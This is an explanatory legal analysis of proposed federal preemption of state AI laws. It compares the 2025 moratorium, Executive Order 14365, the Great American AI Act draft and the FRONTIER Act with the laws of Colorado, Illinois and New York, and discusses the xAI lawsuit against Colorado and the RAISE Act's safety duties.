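# State AI laws that federal preemption would displace: Colorado, Illinois, New York, Texas and Utah

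## What federal preemption is, and how many state AI laws it could reach

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It is now being debated for artificial intelligence because Congress has passed no general AI statute, while several states have passed their own. Colorado and Illinois regulate the use of AI in decisions about people's jobs and other important matters. New York regulates the companies that build the largest models. Texas and Utah ban the use of AI for some purposes and require some disclosures to consumers. Since the spring of 2025, the White House and members of Congress have put forward several measures to override laws like these. The measures differ widely in which state laws they would displace, and some could not displace any by themselves.

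### How federal law displaces state law

Congress's power to preempt state law comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal statutes part of "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject, and court disputes are then mostly about what the statute's words mean. Preemption is implied when the statute has no such provision but a company cannot obey both federal and state law, the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or federal regulation fills a field so completely that it leaves no room for state rules.

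Express preemption clauses often come with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that the preemption clause does not displace. Those laws can still be preempted if they conflict with federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a savings clause in a car-safety statute did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption, and a suit over a missing airbag failed.

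Preemptive statutes also differ in whether they set a ceiling or a floor. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. Federal medical device law, for example, bars states from adding to the federal safety requirements for the devices it covers. A federal floor displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. States may, for example, set a minimum wage above the federal one.

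These rules apply to law that Congress made or authorized, not to a president's instructions to the executive branch. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush directing state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment did not bind Texas. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it, but an agency's opinion that state law must yield cannot. The Food and Drug Administration asserted in the preamble to a labeling rule that federal approval overrode state injury suits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court declined to defer to that view and upheld a Vermont jury's verdict against a drug maker. A policy statement like the one the Federal Trade Commission has proposed on AI faces the same difficulty.

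### The measures, from the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The first and broadest attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill the House passed in May 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but spared laws that facilitate AI. It did not distinguish between developers, the companies that build or substantially modify AI, and deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use it in dealing with people. It would also have covered city ordinances, and Hung (2026) uses one from Portland to ask how much say the clause left at the local level.

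House drafters added an exemption for state laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the exemption was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). A Senate compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five, but senators struck the provision on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

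The idea returned within months. Alvarez (2025), writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the moratorium, reported that House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the annual defense bill in November 2025, with President Trump's public encouragement. When that effort stalled, the president signed Executive Order 14365 in December.

The order puts pressure on states in three ways. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" at odds with the administration's policy, on the ground that they burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. It told the Commerce Department to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. States with onerous AI laws were also to lose eligibility, as far as federal law allows,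 for the money left over after network construction in a federal broadband program of about $42 billion.

None of these steps invalidates a state law. A law challenged by the task force is struck down only if a judge accepts one of the arguments against it, and the same is true in the suit against Colorado. The Commerce Department's list has no legal effect on the laws it includes. A state that loses broadband money may decide to repeal its law, but companies must comply with the law until the legislature repeals it.

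The order's carve-outs cover child safety, most rules on data centers, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. They limit only the legislation that the order told White House advisers to recommend to Congress, and do not restrain the litigation task force. In March 2026, the White House followed up with a framework recommending that Congress pass legislation to displace state laws. The framework also has no legal force of its own. The Daily Signal, in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, favored carrying out the framework through several bills.

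Obernolte's first text on the subject was a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which he released with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on June 4, 2026. The preemption idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under section 121, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment," as quoted in the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The ban would lapse after three years. It would spare laws of general applicability, common-law remedies (such as negligence suits), and laws on the use or deployment of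 AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Section 121 covers "any" AI model, whereas the draft's new federal safety duties apply only to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A state rule on how companies build smaller models would therefore be displaced without a federal rule to replace it. The distinction between development and deployment is also a problem because many state laws involve both, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public looks safe from preemption. But if the same rule forces the company to change how it trains or tests the model before release, a court could plausibly treat it as a rule about either development or deployment.

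Seven weeks later the two sponsors came back with something much narrower. On July 23 they introduced a separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. Section 9 forbids states and localities to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area." There are three such areas:

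- disclosure by developers of how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including test results;
- audits or verification of that work by outsiders;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents and similar events that bear on catastrophic harm.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model helps with a biological weapon. Because the definition covers only risks from frontier models, a state disclosure rule for smaller models probably falls outside the first two areas.

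Four savings provisions exempt some state laws from preemption. States may keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. They may regulate deployers and users, for example through consumer protection or civil rights law, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release." They may keep laws that specifically protect minors from harms arising from AI use, and that provision has no matching exception for developers. They may also keep rules on state governments' own procurement and use of AI.

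Unlike section 121, section 9 has no expiry date. Section 5 of the bill also affects state law. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess the very largest developers, and would make them immune from state-law claims over catastrophic harm from models they assessed. The only exception is a federal action for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. A person injured by such a model in a catastrophe therefore could not sue the organization for ordinary negligence, and section 9's savings provisions would not preserve that suit because they limit only section 9. The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue developers for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

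The hardest word to interpret in the clause is "new." It could mean obligations that states create after the federal act passes, in which case existing laws survive, or it could mean any obligations additional to the federal ones, whatever their date. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws," which fits the first reading. The sponsors evidently intend the second. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes," such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which had already passed their legislatures. That makes the second, broader reading more likely, though a judge would start from the text, and a sponsor's summary is weak evidence of what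 Congress as a whole meant.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a separate Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

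Section 9 would go further than a federal floor, which would leave in force a state law that requires faster incident reports than the federal rule. Section 9 would probably displace that law. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the next one. No federal AI statute currently displaces the state laws at issue.

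### Five questions to ask of any measure

The texts above differ in who they cover, what they cover and when they apply. A reader comparing a state law with a federal measure can work through the differences in this order.

1. Does the measure have the force of law? An enacted statute does, and so does a regulation that Congress authorized. Executive Order 14365, the March framework and an unpassed bill do not, and for them the inquiry ends here, apart from asking what the measure would do if Congress enacted it.
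2. Whom does the state law bind? Section 9 protects only "artificial intelligence developers," a term that excludes a company that is solely a deployer. The 2025 moratorium protected everybody.
3. What duty does the state law impose? Under section 121 the duty has to concern acts before deployment. Under section 9 it has to concern catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. For a floor, one would ask whether the state duty is weaker than the federal one.
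4. Does a savings clause cover it? A child-safety law may survive section 9 even where it binds developers.
5. Was the state law enacted or in force in time? "Continue in effect" in section 121 plainly catches existing laws. "New" in section 9 may not. A state law that the legislature has already repealed or replaced leaves nothing to displace, and section 121 would itself expire.

A hypothetical state law might require the maker of résumé-screening software to test it for bias before selling it to employers. The moratorium would have blocked this law. Section 121 might block it, since testing before sale is an act "prior to" deployment. Section 9 would not, because bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk. The second savings provision does not cover the law, which binds a developer, but no exemption is necessary because the prohibition does not apply in the first place. People often treat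 the third and fourth questions as one, which would give the wrong answer here.

A gap could also open because section 9 has no delayed start, while several of the federal duties do. If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verification organizations, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable license was issued to hire one. If the department took the full 180 days and licensed an organization that same day, the hiring deadline would be August 28, 2028. By then, state duties on the same subjects could have been unenforceable for well over a year. One of the bill's supporters, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked for a fix that would keep state laws in place until the federal replacements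 are ready.

### The argument over one national rule

The sponsors argue that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all fifty. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper. New York's law does not protect residents of a state with no AI law. Companies want to write one safety framework and file one kind of incident report. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, contrasted uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

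States object that Congress keeps proposing to displace their laws before showing it can replace them. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a federal ban, according to *The Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, objected that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, found that states have acted as laboratories, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, and that Congress could now use those laws as a blueprint.

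That last finding weakens the patchwork argument, at least for frontier models. In the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, the California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions and core duties. One difference is that California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident while the other two allow 72 hours, but a company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. The case for uniformity looks stronger for laws on hiring, lending and consumer chatbots, where states have taken different approaches, but section 9 largely leaves those laws in place. The better argument for the FRONTIER Act is that it would add measures a single state would struggle to match, including licensed verifiers and an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model.

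Whether that justifies preemption depends on how much state law would be displaced. The Institute for Law & AI took roughly this position on the June draft, opposing its passage as written but saying it thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. It also described the 2025 moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing." Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected in July that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

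### What "over 1,000 bills" counts

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills, usually as "over 1,000" in 2025. MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks legislation, did count more than 1,000 that year. But a count of proposed bills doesn't show how many laws preemption could displace.

The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025. That is at most a tenth of the 1,000 or more introduced, though the ratio is rough because the two counts come from different organizations. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only 210 bills, in 42 states, in its review of the year. About 20 of them, a little under 10%, became law or cleared their legislatures.

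The trackers report similar rates of passage, but their totals differ about fivefold because they define an AI bill differently. The Forum looked for bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, while the broader lists include almost any bill about AI. The 2025 enactments that the National Conference highlighted include a North Dakota law against using an AI-powered robot to stalk or harass someone, a New York law requiring state agencies to publish an inventory of their automated decision tools, and a Montana "right to compute" law that restrains state regulation. Under the five questions, section 9 displaces none of these laws, because the first binds users, the second binds government, and the third imposes no duty on developers.

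Counts of introduced bills can also include the same proposal twice, because legislators often file it in both chambers. They also miss laws from other years, such as the first broad AI statutes in Colorado and Utah, passed in 2024, and Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026. The December 2025 order has not stopped new state regulation. ABC News, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning.

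The number of state laws affected therefore depends on the federal text. A reasonable guess for the 2025 moratorium is dozens, because it covered both developers and deployers. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act gives three examples, of which only New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 come from the five states considered here.

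## Colorado and Illinois: AI used to decide on jobs, loans and housing

Colorado and Illinois both regulate AI that helps decide who gets a job. Colorado's law also covers loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. Most duties in both states fall on deployers, but Colorado also imposes some on developers. Those matter here because the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause protects only developers. Colorado has also rewritten much of its law, and some federal attacks still target provisions the state has repealed.

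### The 2024 Colorado Act

Colorado passed the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Developers and deployers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of a characteristic such as race, age, sex or disability. A company that carelessly used software with an unlawful disparate impact could therefore breach its duty without meaning to discriminate.

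The Act also required deployers to run a risk management program and write an impact assessment at least once a year, covering the system's purpose, data, risks of discrimination and safeguards against them. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, a deployer could show reasonable care by following the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. Developers had to give deployers technical documentation, publish a statement on their websites and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general.

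Companies never had to do any of this, because Colorado repealed the Act before it took effect. The original start date was February 1, 2026. When Governor Jared Polis signed the Act, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*), and he set up a working group to revise it. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start to June 30, 2026, through SB 25B-004 (Braidwood 2026). On May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the new date, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Act with a different law.

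### What SB 26-189 requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology" rather than AI. The term covers technology that processes personal data to compute an output, such as a score or recommendation, used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. This can include software much simpler than a modern AI model. The law exempts calculators, simple spreadsheets and many other everyday tools. It also exempts chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their use policy forbids that use.

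The law applies when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count. Goodwin thinks this threshold is probably lower than the old "substantial factor" one, so the new law may cover more decisions even though it requires less of companies. The law also sets no minimum company size. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts the law with California's rules, which exempt smaller businesses and apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

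Deployers have four main duties:

- They must tell people, before using the technology, that it will play a part in the decision. A prominent public notice or a link near the transaction is enough.
- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and offer a simple way to request more information. That information includes the product's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. An adverse outcome can be a refusal or materially worse terms.
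- On request, they must explain how to correct inaccurate personal data, and offer "meaningful human review" of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not default to the software's output.
- They must keep records for three years.

Developers must give deployers a general statement of the technology's intended uses and known harmful uses, its known limitations, the known categories of its training data, and instructions for use and human review. They must also provide any information deployers need for their own notices and tell deployers about material updates. These disclosure duties cover only technology that was marketed, configured, sold or licensed to influence consequential decisions, and they do not regulate how developers build or test their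 products.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. SB 26-189 sets no penalty of its own, but a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so, unless it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This cure provision expires on January 1, 2030. The law's main duties apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

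### A refused home loan under both versions

Suppose a mortgage company in Denver buys scoring software from a vendor. The software recommends refusing an applicant, a loan officer reads the recommendation, and the company turns her down. Her file understates her income because a data supplier confused her with somebody else.

Under the 2024 Act, the company would have needed a risk management program and a current impact assessment for the software before the borrower applied, and the vendor would have owed its own duty of care. After the refusal, she could have learned the reasons, corrected her data and appealed to a human. If the software also rejected older applicants at an unlawfully high rate, the attorney general could have sued the company or the vendor for failing to take reasonable care. The Act treated banks as compliant if their regulators already applied equally strict rules.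 SB 26-189 drops that exemption.

Under the new law, the company does not have to do an impact assessment. It posts a notice on its application page, and within 30 days of the refusal it tells the borrower what part the software played. She asks which data the company used, finds the wrong income, and requests a correction and a human review. She cannot demand that the company correct the score, since the law exempts scores, predictions and opinions, but a reviewer who looks at her pay slips should reach a decision based on her real income. Federal credit law already requires lenders to send a notice after a refusal, and Colorado accepts that notice if it also contains what Colorado requires, so the company could comply by adding a few lines about the software.

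If the borrower believes the software discriminated against her, she has to sue under existing anti-discrimination law, because SB 26-189 creates no private right to sue. The court would assign the lender and the vendor each their share of the fault. The vendor would be liable only if the lender had used the software as the vendor intended, and neither could use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. Goodwin argues that this gives both companies a reason to keep doing the testing that Colorado no longer requires. That seems plausible for large vendors, but a small lender that has never faced a discrimination suit may well skip the testing, and the borrower would then have to find the evidence herself.

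### The suit by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado Attorney General Philip Weiser on April 9, 2026, arguing that SB 24-205 was unconstitutional. The Justice Department then joined the case with its own complaint, according to *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

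The Justice Department based its claim on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It argued that a company can prevent unequal outcomes between groups only by considering race, sex or religion when it builds and uses a model. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's conclusion that the Act "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics." The department also objected that the Act exempted algorithms designed to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination."

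The objection to the exemption is stronger than the broader argument, because the exemption treated some race-conscious systems more favorably than others. The broader argument is incomplete, because a lender can compare refusal rates across groups after the fact, find that one input causes the difference without predicting repayment, and remove that input for everyone. The model never uses race. Federal employment law has also imposed liability for disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and the Supreme Court has never held that this violates equal protection. Justice Scalia did warn in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the Court would one day have to face the question.

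The department argues that the Act violates the Constitution, not that federal law preempts it, so if the department won, the Act would be invalid without any act of Congress. But the duty of care that the department attacked is no longer law, and neither is the exemption. A company could still bring a different case challenging SB 26-189's disclosure duties as compelled speech.

The court has not had to decide any of this yet. Weiser and xAI jointly asked it to put enforcement on hold, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed (Cole, *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the order to April 27 and calls it a temporary restraining order, but the judge was granting the joint motion and did not rule that the Act was unlawful.

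The order also covers "any legislation replacing or amending" the Act from the same legislative session, so it applies to SB 26-189. It bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs before the court rules on a new motion from xAI for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days afterward. xAI had until June 11 to file that motion. Read literally, the order means that if the court has not ruled by January 10, 2027, Weiser could never pursue a violation committed that day unless the court changed the order. Companies would still have a legal duty to comply. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the suit was pending and enforcement still suspended.

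### The attorney general's rules

SB 26-189 leaves important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on refusal notices and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules a first draft for August 11, a revised draft after comments, and a hearing for October 26.

The August draft offered two possible standards for deciding when technology "materially influences" a decision, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft also extended obligations to "midstream" developers, the companies between the original developer and the deployer.

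The revised draft came out on October 6. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The main dispute is over the draft's presumption that the technology materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The Denver lender would meet all three conditions. It could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the loan officer had independently reviewed substantial information about the borrower.

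Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a careful officer reaches the same answer as the software for her own reasons. That is true, and it weakens the incentive to pay for careful human review. But only the lender has records of how its officer decided, and without them a borrower or the attorney general could rarely prove that the software influenced the decision. The presumption therefore puts the burden on the lender, which can rebut it.

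The Chamber also objected to a requirement that deployers name each source of personal data, down to particular data brokers and employers. The statute refers to "types, categories, and sources," which could support either side's reading. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between final rules and compliance because it expected the final rules only shortly before January 1. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise would not bind the office later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups also complained of conflicts with existing laws.

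Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay jointly filed comments that called the rules a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade their responsibilities. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility."

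### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of implied preemption

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on state AI laws that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Colorado had repealed that ban two months earlier. Executive Order 14365 had directed the commission to explain when the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.

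The theory is that state law conflicts with federal law because a developer cannot obey both. Suppose a model accurately predicts that members of one group repay loans less often, and a state makes the developer change the prediction. The developer would then give lenders a less accurate prediction, which could deceive them and so violate federal law.

This theory works only if the state law compels deception, and the 2024 Act did not. It required reasonable care and did not dictate any particular output. Under the commission's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A vendor that removes an input from its model and accurately describes the new score does not mislead anyone. The theory is most persuasive where a vendor could satisfy the state only by making its product less accurate while still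 advertising it as the most accurate available, but even then the vendor could change the advertisement.

A broader claim, that federal consumer protection law leaves no room for state rules on AI, would be even harder to defend, since states have enforced their own deceptive practices laws alongside the federal one for decades. The theory barely applies to Colorado's SB 26-189, which now requires companies to tell people more about a decision but doesn't require them to change the output.

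### Illinois HB 3773

Illinois added AI provisions to its general anti-discrimination law, the Illinois Human Rights Act, through HB 3773, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in August 2024. The provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, and apply to recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal and the other terms of employment, but not to loans or housing.

An employer violates the law if it uses AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination based on a protected characteristic. The worker does not have to prove intent, whereas Texas law requires it. A hiring tool that rejects women at an unlawfully high rate can make the employer liable even if nobody there knew about it, and the text includes no defense for employers who bought the tool from a reputable vendor.

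Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. Because many American neighborhoods are racially segregated, a model that favors some ZIP codes can sort applicants by race. The words "as a proxy" make it unclear whether this rule covers an employer that uses ZIP codes for another purpose, such as estimating commuting time. But if the result is discriminatory, the worker can rely on the ban on discriminatory effects instead.

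Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for any of these purposes. The provision requires notice to "an employee" but also covers recruitment, so it is unclear whether job applicants must be notified. The law leaves the timing, circumstances and form of notice to rules from the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which circulated a draft in December 2025. Employers cannot wait for the final rules before complying, because the statute itself requires notice.

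Illinois requires no impact assessment and, unlike Colorado, no documentation from developers, but it gives workers much stronger individual remedies. A worker can file a charge with the department within two years and then take the case to the state's Human Rights Commission or to court. Remedies include back pay, reinstatement, damages and attorney's fees. In Colorado, a person who never receives the required notice can only complain to the attorney general.

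### What the federal measures would reach

The executive order and the commission's statement do not have the force of law, so they displace nothing in either state. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked nearly all of Colorado's law and probably the AI provisions in Illinois too. Illinois workers would have lost the notice of AI use. They could still have relied on the Human Rights Act's older ban on job discrimination, because it does not single out AI.

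Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would not preempt either law. An Illinois employer or a Colorado lender that only uses AI is not a "developer," and its duties do not concern catastrophic risk. The savings clause for state regulation of deployers and users, which mentions civil rights law, also protects these duties. Both laws predate the bill, so their duties may not count as "new."

Colorado's developer duties are more exposed to preemption, because the savings clause for deployer laws does not protect substantive obligations on developers in areas such as model training. A duty to describe training data is arguably such an obligation. But section 9 does not apply to a description of the limits of mortgage software in the first place, because that is not a catastrophic-risk disclosure.

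Section 121 of the June draft would be a more serious threat because it would ban state rules about what developers do before deployment. A vendor has to assemble its documentation before the lender starts using the software, so it could argue that Colorado regulates development. Colorado would answer that the duty applies only when a vendor sells a product for consequential decisions, and that section 121 spared laws on use and deployment. I think Colorado has the better argument on the statute's text, but a court could go either way. The repealed duty of care would have been much easier to attack because it affected how developers built and tested their systems.

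The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act may already limit what Colorado can require in notices to rejected borrowers. The act requires companies to notify people they refuse because of a credit report, and it expressly preempts state requirements on the subject matter of those notices. A lender that relied on a credit report could argue that Colorado may not add to the notice. Colorado could reply that an explanation of the software's role is a different subject. The lender's argument would not help an employer or landlord that used no credit report, and it would not affect Colorado's duties for developers.

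## New York's RAISE Act: safety duties for developers of the largest models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies to companies that train frontier models and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It deals mainly with catastrophic risk, unlike the Colorado and Illinois laws on hiring and lending, so the FRONTIER Act would displace much more of New York's law than of theirs if Congress passes it.

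### From the June 2025 bill to the final law

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, originally wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, let an outsider review it, disclose major incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), amendments removed the outside review and the whistleblower protections before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Bores's office thought state labor law already protected most of those whistleblowers.

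The strictest remaining provision of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred companies from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban under strict liability. But the word "unreasonable" makes the standard seem closer to negligence, since a court would have to decide how much risk a careful company would accept.

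Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a milder law. A New York governor who objects to parts of a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsor and legislative leaders. The governor then signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second bill that makes the agreed changes. Until the second bill becomes law, the first one stands as written. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and its text set a start date 90 days later, on March 19, 2026. She signed the amending bill on March 27. On a literal reading, the original June version was in force for eight days.

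Hochul's opening offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the June bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to Bores, some in the industry were presenting SB 53 as the most any state should require. The sponsors wanted to go further. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* accuses tech lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill.

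| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Changes agreed in December 2025 | Final law (S 8828), March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | A revenue test replaces the spending test | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties before release | Publish a safety protocol; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Ban on release dropped; safety plans must give more detail | Transparency report for all; published safety framework for large developers |
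| Outside audits | None | None | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | 72 hours kept; Hochul had proposed 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
| Enforcing office | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new oversight office | Attorney general, plus an office in the Department of Financial Services |

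The industry got most of what it wanted, including fines a tenth of the original size. The final law also drops the June bill's coverage of some "distilled" models, which are smaller models that a company trains to imitate a larger one. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a higher fine for repeat violations and an office with power to write rules. Gounardes told reporters that New York now had "the strongest law in the country." That is fair for incident reporting, but the RAISE Act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies.

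### What the final law requires

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), numbered S 8828, replaced the entire June text and divides companies into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. A business that only builds products on another company's model has no duties under the law.

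A large developer must register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. It files a statement naming its owners and contacts, renews it every two years, and pays a share of the oversight office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The developer must also publish a safety framework that describes "in detail" how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages models used only inside the company. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the attorney general can fine it for breaking them. The sponsors' demand for detail mattered because the threat of fines gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible.

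When any frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to, large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models.

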